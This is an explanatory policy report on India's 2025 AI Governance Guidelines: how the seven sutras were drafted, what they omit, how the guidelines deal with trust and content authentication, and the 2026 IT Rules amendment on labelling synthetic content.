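# The seven sutras of India's AI Governance Guidelines

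## Who wrote the guidelines and what force they have

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the Indian government's main policy document on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued them on 5 November 2025, and they have no legal force. The document is about sixty pages long. It opens with seven guiding principles, called sutras after the short rules or aphorisms of Sanskrit literature, then gives recommendations, an action plan and practical advice for companies and regulators.

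The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Balaraman Ravindran and colleagues, broadly propose that India regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would answer to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, and a telecoms company to the telecoms regulator, much as they do now. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a single statute that sorts AI systems by risk and puts strict requirements on the riskiest. Among the countries surveyed in an annex to the guidelines, India is probably closest to Singapore, which relies on voluntary frameworks, and the United Kingdom, where existing regulators apply a shared set of principles.

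### From advisory group to final text

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its senior science official, the Principal Scientific Adviser. The group's members came from the relevant ministries. Its task, according to IndiaAI, the website of the government's AI programme, was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", but the final document's title does not include the word "regulatory".

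Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, led the subcommittee that wrote the draft, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary from a US–India business forum. The subcommittee looked for gaps in existing law and proposed ways to fill them. Sources differ slightly on the dates. USISPF gives 9 November 2023 as the date of the advisory group, while the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, gives that date for the subcommittee. They also differ by a day on when the draft came out, 6 or 7 January 2025.

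MeitY released the draft for public comment. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gave 27 January as the closing date, but the ministry accepted comments until 27 February. The draft's main institutional proposal was a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, which the final text includes under another name.

Government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. The annex records this total but not who asked for what, so a reader cannot trace a change in the text to the people who wanted it.

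In July 2025 MeitY formed a second group, the drafting committee, to review the comments and write the final version. Ravindran chaired it too, and two other members of the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, joined him, so three people who had worked on the draft helped judge the criticism of it.

The launch announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists eleven committee members. Five were officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI Mission (the programme that pays for computing power, datasets and training) or the Department of Telecommunications. Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty were fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The others, besides Ravindran, were Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and Sharma, who co-founded the software think tank iSPIRT. Nobody on the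 list came from a sector regulator (a public body that supervises one field, such as the Reserve Bank), which is odd given that the committee left most of the enforcement to sector regulators. Consumer and civil liberties groups were not represented either.

The committee's terms of reference called for a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while reducing risks, and for guidance that would make it easier to do business and make Indian firms more competitive. The committee took the seven sutras from the FREE-AI report, an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a Reserve Bank committee, and adapted them for use in every sector.

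The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025. He summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", which is not one of the seven sutras. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, described the policy more specifically: "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible."

### November 2025 or February 2026?

Some later accounts wrongly date the release to February 2026, and the government caused at least part of the confusion. On 15 February 2026 its press office issued an explainer, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which described the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". India hosted that summit, an international meeting on AI, in New Delhi the same month. In October a news agency report, IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), still described the guidelines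 as "released earlier this year".

The guidelines were launched on 5 November 2025. The launch announcement carries that date, and a minister gave Parliament the same date that December. The explainer's reference list also includes the web address of the PDF that the ministry published in November. A summary and a summit followed in February.

The summit had its own sutras, which are separate from the seven in the guidelines but easy to confuse with them. A Press Information Bureau note from that month lists three of them (People, Planet and Progress) as principles for international cooperation on AI.

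The explainer is a mostly reliable guide to the November text. It copies five of the sutras almost word for word and rewords two, People First and Fairness and Equity. It also contains some errors, such as listing the AI Safety Institute in its opening summary among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend creating, when the November text describes it as already established. The November text is therefore the better source where exact wording matters.

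### What the document contains

The guidelines come in four parts. Part 1 sets out the seven sutras, each in a single paragraph. In plain words:

1. Trust is the Foundation: AI will not deliver its benefits at scale unless people can trust the technology, the firms that build it and the bodies that supervise it.
2. People First: AI should serve and empower people, and humans should keep final control as far as possible.
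3. Innovation over Restraint: all else being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: AI should not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities, and should help to include them.
5. Accountability: those who build AI systems and those who put them into service should be visible and answerable, according to their role, the risk and the care they took.
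6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, to the extent technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: AI systems should have safeguards, withstand shocks and waste as few resources as possible.

Part 2 is the longest and contains the recommendations, grouped under six headings that the committee calls pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Accountability is the only pillar that shares its name with a sutra. The committee ties human review of AI decisions to the People First sutra, but it seldom states which sutra a recommendation is meant to carry out.

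Part 3 is an action plan. In the short term, the government should set up the new bodies, develop a way of classifying AI risks that suits India, and work out who is liable for what. Common standards, a national database of AI incidents (cases in which an AI system causes or might cause harm), and amendments to existing laws follow in the medium term. New laws come in the long term, if new risks require them. The plan gives no dates for these phases.

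In Part 4, the Guidelines advise companies to obey existing law, adopt voluntary codes, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain. They advise regulators to concentrate on "real and present harm" and avoid heavy requirements, such as licences or prior approval, unless the regulators think them necessary.

The guidelines propose three bodies to coordinate AI governance. The AI Governance Group (AIGG) would be a small, permanent group that coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators, studies new risks and gaps in the law, and issues guidelines. The committee suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as its chair, with seats for MeitY, the home and foreign ministries, and regulators including the Reserve Bank and the telecoms authority, TRAI. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, potential risks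 and what other countries are doing. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) would test AI systems, draft standards and advise government and industry. None of the three would impose penalties, since enforcement would stay with the ministries and sector regulators. In 2026, MeitY formed an inter-ministerial group with a name slightly different from the AIGG's.

### Legal status

Ignoring a sutra is not in itself illegal. A company faces legal consequences only if the same conduct violates a statute or a regulator's rules, which apply with or without the guidelines.

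The committee chose this approach because it concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks of AI, and that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". An annex matches harms to statutes. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording made with AI, can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent comes under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and falsely advertising an AI product's abilities comes under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019.

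It is unclear how much reassurance that table offers. Parliament had passed the data protection act more than two years before the guidelines came out, but the act was not yet in force because the government had not issued the final rules. The committee wrote that existing laws work only if regulators enforce them predictably and on time, and it called for an urgent review to find the gaps. One of its examples is the law against prenatal sex selection, which Parliament did not write with AI in mind. A model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, and the committee wanted someone to check whether the law covers that.

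The government confirmed this reading in Parliament. On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told the upper house that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies and rely on existing law. The official version of his reply is headlined *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), which cannot be literally true, because a document without legal force cannot forbid a company to deploy anything. If a risky system is stopped, it will be under an older statute or by a sector regulator using powers it already had.

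Even so, the committee wanted some measures to be mandatory. It recommended requiring organisations to offer a working complaints channel ("Mandate grievance redressal mechanisms"). It also recommended requiring human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors that involve critical infrastructure. And it wanted the government to impose obligations on those who build, deploy and use AI, in proportion to their role and the risk of harm.

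The guidelines recommend that someone impose duties on complaints channels and human oversight, but do not impose them. A regulator with the right powers, or Parliament, would have to do that, and the committee did not name who should. The committee was also inconsistent about how firm it meant to be. In the main text on accountability, organisations that deploy AI "should" set up complaints channels, in several languages and with reasonable response times. The list of recommendations at the end of the same chapter uses "mandate" instead, while Part 4 lists the complaints channel among the points that "should" guide industry. The explainer uses "mandate" for both complaints and human oversight, which makes the guidelines look more binding than they are.

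The committee wrote that regulators may turn some of the voluntary measures into mandatory minimum requirements as the industry matures. The only timetable it offered was that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months.

The government's view of legislation has since changed. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). He added that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work. Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The paper missed its deadline, and on 6 December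 Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. India still has no general law on AI, and the standing of the guidelines has not changed since they were published.

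## How the seven principles were chosen and what the list leaves out

The seven sutras began as principles for banks. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) announced a committee on the responsible and ethical use of AI in finance on 6 December 2024, and the RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* came out in August 2025. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired the committee. Its seven other members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India and an official from the RBI's fintech department.

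The RBI surveyed banks, other lenders and fintech companies, which were largely the ones that would have to comply with any new rules, and followed up with some of their technology chiefs. The committee also consulted more widely and reviewed what other countries were doing. It concluded from the surveys and consultations that it should put particular emphasis on innovation, which probably helps explain why a list of ethical principles includes one called Innovation over Restraint.

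Half of the RBI committee (Ravindran, Ghosh, Matthan and Abhishek Singh of MeitY) also sat on the drafting committee, which MeitY set up a month before the RBI report appeared. The drafting committee therefore adapted a list that four of its own members had helped write. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives only one reason for using the RBI list, which is that it was "a useful set of principles". The committee said it changed the wording to apply across sectors, stay neutral between technologies and fit its own recommendations, but it did not explain why it preferred this list to the others available.

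The guidelines borrowed more than the principles from the RBI document. Both documents group their recommendations under six pillars, and three of these (infrastructure, capacity and policy) are nearly the same. The RBI's pillar on protecting people from harm has no direct equivalent in the guidelines, and the closest is risk mitigation. The government's explainer of February 2026 does not mention the RBI list.

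### From banks to everyone

The names of the seven sutras are identical in the two documents. The text under them differs:

| Sutra | FREE-AI report (finance) | Guidelines (all sectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust is "non-negotiable"; AI should enhance public trust in the financial system | Trust "must be embedded across the value chain", from the technology to its supervisors and users |
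| People First | AI should "defer to human judgment and citizen interest"; humans can override it; people know when they are dealing with AI | Humans should "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems" |
| Innovation over Restraint | "Responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", all else being equal | Same sentence, plus a call to "actively encourage adoption" in pursuit of national goals |
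| Fairness and Equity | Outcomes should be unbiased; AI should widen access to financial services | Outcomes should be "fair, unbiased", including for marginalised communities; AI should promote inclusive development |
| Accountability | "Accountability rests with the entities deploying AI" and cannot pass to the model | "Developers and deployers should remain visible and accountable", according to function, risk and due diligence |
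| Understandable by Design | Outcomes "should be understood by the entities deploying them" | Explanations for users and regulators, "to the extent technically feasible" |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Resilience to "physical, infrastructural, and cyber risks"; energy efficiency | Safeguards to "minimise risks of harm"; environmental responsibility; smaller models |

The biggest omission is in People First. The RBI committee wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content, but the drafting committee left this out of its version. A regulator might read a duty to notify people into the sixth sutra, which calls for "disclosures" about how a system works, since a company can hardly explain a system without revealing that it exists. But that sutra applies only as far as is technically feasible, a limit that makes little sense for notice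 because it is always feasible to tell a caller that the voice on the line is a machine.

The RBI committee also wrote that humans should be able to override AI, but did not say which ones. A bank could presumably comply by giving that power to a loan officer rather than the applicant. The drafting committee moved the point from the sutra to its chapter on risk mitigation, where it recommends human review at critical decision points.

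The drafting committee broadened the RBI committee's accountability principle but also weakened it. The RBI committee made whoever deploys an AI system fully answerable for its decisions, however automated, which is natural for a regulator that supervises banks but generally not the companies that build their models. The drafting committee extended accountability to developers, which matters when a small clinic buys a diagnostic tool it cannot inspect. But it dropped the word "fully" and the statement that nobody can delegate accountability to an algorithm.

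The RBI's version of Understandable by Design requires a bank to understand the outcomes of its own system. The guidelines recommend explanations for users and regulators, but don't explicitly expect deployers to understand the system themselves. Combining the two versions would have made the principle stronger.

The RBI committee was also writing for a different setting, an industry with a powerful supervisor. It wanted financial regulators to build an AI policy on the sutras and treat them as "minimum baseline standards", and its recommendations specified who should act and how soon. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants has no supervisor like the RBI. An annex to the guidelines lists four statutes, on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste atrocities, that might apply if the software discriminates, but it is much less clear who would turn "fair, unbiased" into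 a test that the software has to pass.

### What earlier lists contained

India had other lists to choose from. NITI Aayog published seven principles for responsible AI in 2021 and based them on the Constitution. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. India is not an OECD member, but as a member of the G20 it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

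MeitY's January 2025 draft had eight principles. Its recommendations drew largely on the OECD's work, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines A Glimpse Into Proposed AI Regulation In India*. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* (Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which the subcommittee also called the principles of NITI Aayog and NASSCOM, the software industry's association, "a good baseline". Ravindran chaired that subcommittee and also the committee that used neither set of principles ten months later.

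| Theme | NITI Aayog, 2021 | OECD, as revised in 2024 | January 2025 draft | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety and reliability | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Fairness | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Part of the principle on human rights | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity |
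| Privacy | Privacy and security | Part of the principle on human rights | Privacy and security | None |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Understandable by Design |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Human values | Positive human values | Human rights and democratic values | Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First |
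| Growth and innovation | None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Innovation over Restraint |
| Technology as a tool of regulation | None | None | Digital-by-design governance | None |
| Trust | None | None | None | Trust is the Foundation |

Five of the themes appear in every list. Trust is new as a principle, since earlier lists mostly presented it as the result of following the others. Earlier lists included innovation, but none ranked it above caution. The final list splits the draft's "inclusive and sustainable innovation" across three sutras, with innovation in the third, inclusion in the fourth and sustainability in the seventh.

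Digital-by-design governance is no longer a principle, but the recommendations still include it as techno-legal measures, which build a legal requirement into the design of a system. The Centre for Internet & Society had objected to the principle because a digital-first approach could exclude people without internet access. It cited research finding that a blockchain land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh had weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the January subcommittee had wanted periodic reviews of techno-legal tools to check that they respected free speech and privacy. The drafting committee's closest equivalent was a call for scrutiny of the privacy risks of tools that trace AI-generated content.

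The list also no longer refers to rights. The OECD's second principle covers human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Under People First, AI should reflect "the value systems of the people" it serves, but a community's values can conflict with an individual's rights.

Earlier frameworks also commonly included a duty to tell people when AI is in use. The OECD's Principle 1.3, *Transparency and explainability*, commits companies to making people aware that they are interacting with AI, including at work, and the January draft had a similar line. The drafting committee therefore had at least two models for this duty besides the RBI's, but used none of them in its sutras.

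Some critics of the January draft had asked for a more Indian list of principles. Dadhich and colleagues, from an Indian law school and a Swiss consultancy, objected that the draft relied too heavily on principles from the Global North. They argued that poorer countries have more urgent uses for AI and so face a different balance of risk and reward. The Centre for Internet & Society called the OECD's list a good first step, but suggested mapping all the principles published by international bodies, companies and civil society and working out which mattered most for India.

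The list from India's central bank, the RBI, partly answers the first complaint, though most of its content is familiar from the lists it replaced. As for the mapping exercise, the annex on other countries compares their laws and policies, not their principles. The RBI committee was not especially broad. It had eight members, none of them representing bank customers, while the OECD began with more than fifty experts, including people from trade unions and civil society.

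A newspaper report from the day of the launch, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), noted that the final text "strips away much of the previous work" by NITI Aayog and the OECD, and described a shift in emphasis from minimising risk to promoting innovation with guardrails. Ravindran said at the time that the committee had kept the word "regulation" out of the title so that people would not think the document would throttle adoption. The RBI list suited that aim better than the draft's list did, though the committee never gave this as its reason for choosing it.

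### Privacy

Privacy is the most conspicuous omission. It has no sutra, no pillar and no entry in the guidelines' glossary, although the committee mentions it in passing as one of the "key pillars of AI governance".

The drafting committee adapted the sutras from the RBI's list, which has no privacy principle either. The omission matters less in banking, where companies already work under rules on data protection, cybersecurity and outsourcing. The RBI committee reviewed those rules and also called for anonymisation and other privacy-enhancing technology in its proposed shared pool of financial data. The drafting committee extended the sutras to schools, shops and social media, where the banking rules do not apply.

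The drafting committee did not explain why it omitted privacy from the list, but it seems to have left the subject mainly to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The act requires organisations to have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and limits how they can use data they collected for a particular purpose. None of these duties applied yet when the guidelines came out.

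MeitY issued the final rules in mid-November 2025, little more than a week after the launch, with a three-stage timetable. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which enforces the act, took effect at once. Those on consent managers, intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties, including notice, consent, security and the right to have data erased, start after eighteen months, in May 2027. Until then, companies mostly have to follow older rules under the Information Technology Act, which cover only sensitive data such as passwords, medical records and biometrics. The explainer lists the 2023 act among existing safeguards but does not mention that its main duties had yet to begin.

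The drafting committee was also ambivalent about the data protection act, the main legal protection for privacy, and thought the government might need to loosen it. The committee asked whether limiting data to the purpose it was collected for is compatible with how modern AI works, and it recommended considering amendments "to encourage innovation". But it also suggested one possible new right for individuals, data portability, which would let people take their data from one service to another.

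The guidelines' other proposals on privacy are scattered through the document. The guidelines recommend that companies adopt voluntary privacy measures and explore privacy-enhancing technology, that regulators encourage technical tools that protect privacy, and that the AI Safety Institute research the issue. The committee also suggested a seat for the Data Protection Board on the AI Governance Group, and discussed DEPA, a consent-based system for sharing data.

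Overlap with existing law does not seem to explain why the list has no privacy sutra. Statutes already protect privacy with legal force that a sutra lacks, and the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. But Fairness and Equity also overlaps with several anti-discrimination statutes, and the committee kept it.

A principle is also useful where the law has gaps. The 2023 act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on holiday photographs that people posted publicly of themselves. The model could be accurate for every group, secure and well documented, and the company could name the person responsible. The project would not clearly conflict with any of the seven sutras, although a regulator could try to stretch the phrase "ethical safeguards" in People First to cover it. A privacy principle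 would at least have given the regulator something to cite.

The Prime Minister's later list of AI principles, M.A.N.A.V., does not name privacy either. According to the Press Information Bureau, its five headings cover ethics, accountability in governance, national sovereignty, access and inclusion, and the validity and legitimacy of AI systems.

### "Do no harm"

"Do No Harm" is not one of the seven sutras, though readers may have taken it for one because the headline of the Press Information Bureau release on the launch called it the "core principle" of India's AI framework. Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors* listed the correct seven. Sood introduced the phrase at the launch but did not use it in his preface to the guidelines.

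The phrase "do no harm" probably came from the January draft, where it was half of the principle on human-centred values. Sood chaired the advisory group that oversaw that draft. When the drafting committee switched to the RBI list, which had no such principle, the phrase disappeared along with privacy.

Taken literally, a rule against doing harm would fit badly with the sutras that replaced it. An AI tool that reads chest X-rays in districts with no radiologist might find many cases of tuberculosis that would otherwise go untreated, but also wrongly clear some patients, who then delay seeking care. A strict rule against doing harm would count heavily against using the tool. The third sutra, whose aim is the most overall benefit while reducing potential harm, would probably favour using it with safeguards. Sood may have meant something similar, since he went straight on to talk about sandboxes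 for innovation and "risk mitigation within a flexible, adaptive system".

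## Trust as the foundation

According to the first sutra, the benefits of AI "will not be realised at scale" without trust. The executive summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* states that without trust, "innovation and adoption will stagnate". The sutra calls for trust in the underlying technology, in the organisations that build AI tools, in the institutions that supervise them, and in users to behave responsibly.

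This list omits deployers. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read her scan has to trust the hospital as well as the software company, which she has probably never heard of. The Accountability sutra does cover deployers, so the omission may just be loose drafting.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in a chatbot is an attitude, a willingness to rely on its answers. The chatbot is trustworthy if it is reliable enough to deserve that trust. People often trust what is unreliable or distrust what is reliable. They trust swindlers, for example, and doctors may not use an accurate diagnostic tool because they are suspicious of it. If a government raises trust in AI without making AI more trustworthy, it leaves people easier to harm.

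The sutra uses "trust" in two senses, and the guidelines' glossary doesn't define the word, though it does define "deepfake" and "explainability". Trust in the underlying technology must mean something like reliability, because nobody can build an attitude into software. But the prediction about adoption has to be about attitudes, since people decide whether to use a tool based on what they believe about it.

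The recommendations are similarly mixed. Safety testing, technical standards and consistent enforcement of the law would make AI systems more trustworthy. But the chapter on capacity building recommends increasing "societal trust" through training and "publicity campaigns", and the action plan lists improved societal trust as an expected outcome. The same campaigns are supposed to teach people about the risks of AI, which might well lower their trust, sometimes with good reason.

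The committee presumably wanted people to trust AI when they have good reason to, but the guidelines don't define trust. The committee could have drawn a definition from a report listed in an annex, the Indian edition of an international technical report on trustworthiness in AI. Without a definition, an official could count an advertising campaign that raised public trust as progress on the first sutra, even if AI systems had become no more trustworthy.

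### Does adoption depend on trust?

The committee gave no evidence for its prediction that adoption will stagnate without trust. Even if people who trust AI use it more, they may have come to trust it by using it.

Many people also have no say in whether they encounter AI. According to the February 2026 explainer, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, nearly 90 per cent of Indian startups use AI in some form. A startup may adopt AI because its competitors have, whatever its customers think. A loan applicant cannot easily refuse to let the lender's model score her. In cases like hers, adoption can go ahead without trust, and it matters more whether the model is trustworthy.

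A weaker version of the prediction is more plausible. People who distrust AI may still use it for recipes and homework but not for medical or legal questions, where the benefits could be larger. That may be what the committee meant by "at scale".

### The techno-legal approach

The committee's main technical means of building trust is the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design so that, in the committee's words, "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The committee modelled this on Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment network. A UPI payment does not go through until the customer enters a PIN, so the system itself largely enforces the rule that customers must authorise payments. One of the committee's references on the approach is a Q&A from iSPIRT, the think tank of committee member Sharad Sharma.

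The committee recommended techno-legal measures only where regulators have a clear objective and the measure is likely to benefit a large number of people. It noted that these measures tend to work best when tested beforehand. It also wanted them to support, not replace, laws and voluntary measures.

Another condition, which the committee did not spell out, is that a computer has to be able to check whether someone has followed the rule. It can easily check whether a customer entered the right PIN, but checking whether a video is deceptive is much harder. The Indian government has relied on technical measures more heavily for deepfakes than for any other problem.

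### How content authentication works

Content authentication means establishing whether AI generated or altered a piece of content and where the content came from. The two main methods are watermarks and signed provenance records.

An AI image generator adds a watermark by slightly changing the pixels in a pattern that is invisible to people but that matching software can detect. According to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, the best watermarks can survive cropping, rotation and added noise. They can also survive a screenshot, which strips out any information stored alongside the image. But an image has a watermark only if the generator added one, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually turn watermarking off. Attackers can also try to remove a watermark or copy one onto a real photograph.

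A provenance record is a history attached to the file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and works roughly as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down what it did, for example "recorded by this camera" or "generated by this model".
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
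3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the file since the signing.

A valid signature proves that the key holder vouched for the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but it does not prove that the scene in the video happened. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and many apps remove it when they compress a video.

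The committee acknowledged that malicious actors can bypass these tools and that the tools carry risks to privacy. A record of which phone made a video, and when, could expose a whistleblower.

The Mozilla Foundation rated visible labels poorly because bad actors can easily avoid them and too many warnings can deepen public mistrust. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, proposed voluntary C2PA records for all online content instead of mandatory labels on AI content. The drafting committee leaned the same way, recommending an international expert committee to develop standards "with a focus on certifying information as genuine".

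### The 2026 amendment to the IT Rules

MeitY took the opposite course and required platforms to label synthetic content. It published draft rules in October 2025, two weeks before the guidelines, and issued the final version on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. Unlike the guidelines, the rules are binding, and a platform that breaks them can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

The amendment introduced a new legal category, "synthetically generated information". Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the definition, which has three parts:

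- The content must be "audio, visual or audio-visual information" that someone has "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" with a computer.
- It must appear "to be real, authentic or true".
- It must depict a person or event in a way that is, or is likely to seem, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

The definition does not mention AI, so a skilful edit in ordinary photo software could qualify. It does not cover plain text. The rules exempt routine editing such as colour correction, good-faith documents and teaching materials, and accessibility features such as subtitles, provided they do not misrepresent the original or create a false record.

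Services that let users create or share synthetic content must use technical measures, including automated tools, to block prohibited content, which covers child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents, material on obtaining or preparing weapons or explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. They must label all other synthetic content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier that points to the service whose systems made or altered the content. MeitY dropped the October draft's requirement that labels cover at least 10% of the content.

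Before publishing an upload, the largest social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is synthetic.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for handling content and complaints:

| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
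| Remove nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images, after a complaint from the person affected | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on certain other removal requests from users | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users of the consequences of breaking the rules | Every year | Every three months |

Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a public information portal, explains that the three-hour limit starts with a court order or a notice from an official, so an ordinary user cannot trigger it by reporting a post. The limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI was involved.

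### Objections and court cases

Platforms had ten days to prepare for the rules. In *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, objected to the short notice and to duties missing from the October draft. It argued that unreliable detection and very short deadlines would push platforms to remove lawful posts as a precaution, and asked the government to pause the rules and consult again. Some of its complaints were weaker. For instance, it pointed out that no standard technique can identify AI-generated text, but the rules' definition excludes text.

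The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group that often disagrees with large platforms, made the same complaint about consultation. It said the final rules contained sweeping prohibitions that the public had never seen in draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). In another sign of haste, the Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, corrected a passage that cited the code of criminal procedure but omitted the penal code.

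ThePrint reported that the government thought platforms could easily meet the three-hour limit, though industry doubted it. Nishith Desai Associates, which had commented on the draft, was more positive than most critics. It called the amendment a good step but warned that platforms might protect themselves by labelling too much content as synthetic, until users stopped noticing the labels.

In April 2026, MeitY proposed going further by keeping labels on visual content on screen for the whole duration, as Outlook Money's *MeitY Proposes Continuous Labels On AI Content* (2026) reported. It took comments until 7 May. The ministry added this proposal to a wider draft that would also oblige platforms to follow its advisories. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) criticised that draft as a risk to privacy and free expression.

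By the autumn, disputes over removals had reached the courts. The rules do not require anyone to tell users when the government orders a takedown, but a High Court held that notice is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In November the Delhi High Court took up a petition from the legal news site LiveLaw (2026), which wanted Instagram to restore two reels reporting on Supreme Court proceedings and challenged mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. Six days later an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing filed a similar challenge. Sinha (2026) reported in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* that the challenge alleged Meta's systems had become a tool for suppressing lawful political speech.

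These disputes are about more than deepfakes, and the November petitions are very recent. But the first sutra also calls for trust in the institutions that supervise AI. If automated systems are removing accurate court reporting and opposition posts, the IT Rules could easily do more to reduce trust in the government than to build it.

### A real video and a convincing fake

Suppose a street vendor films a policeman taking a bribe. Her old phone attaches no provenance record, and the clip becomes blurry from compression as it passes through several messaging groups. The same week, someone posts a fake video of an election official announcing that a polling station has moved. The forger made it with an open model that adds no watermark, played it on a high-quality screen, and filmed the screen with a camera that signs its recordings. The signature is valid, and the record correctly gives the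 camera and the time.

Both uploaders tell the platform that their videos are not synthetic. The fake may well pass the platform's check because it has a signed record from a camera. The vendor's clip has no such record, and its blurring could set off an automated detector. The platform could lose its immunity for knowingly letting an unlabelled fake through but risks much less by labelling a real video as synthetic, so it might well label the wrong one. If the policeman then complains that the vendor's clip is a fake impersonating him, the platform has two hours to decide, and removing the clip is the safest choice.

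Better technology would help prevent the forgery. A camera with a depth sensor can often tell a flat screen from a real scene, and the C2PA system can withdraw trust from keys that people have misused. But these measures would do little for the vendor. The more people expect genuine videos to carry a certificate, the less they will believe her video, which has none. The committee's preference for certifying genuine content therefore has a drawback too, mainly for people with cheap phones and anyone who removes the record to protect a source.

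The first sutra does not help a platform decide whether believing a fake is worse than dismissing a real video. A sensible rule would treat a provenance record as evidence of where a file came from and a missing record as no evidence, but the committee did not recommend one. Its proposed public training could at least teach people what a provenance record proves, which is probably more useful here than a general campaign to raise trust.

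### DEPA for AI Training

The committee's other main example of the techno-legal approach is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). None of the sutras is specifically about privacy, but DEPA is meant to build some privacy into how organisations share personal data.

DEPA began in finance. When a customer applies for a loan, the lender can ask for her bank statements through a consent manager, an intermediary that handles permissions. If she agrees, the system creates a consent token, a digital record of which data she will share, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. Her bank checks the token before releasing any data. This kind of rule suits a techno-legal measure because a computer can easily check whether a valid token exists.

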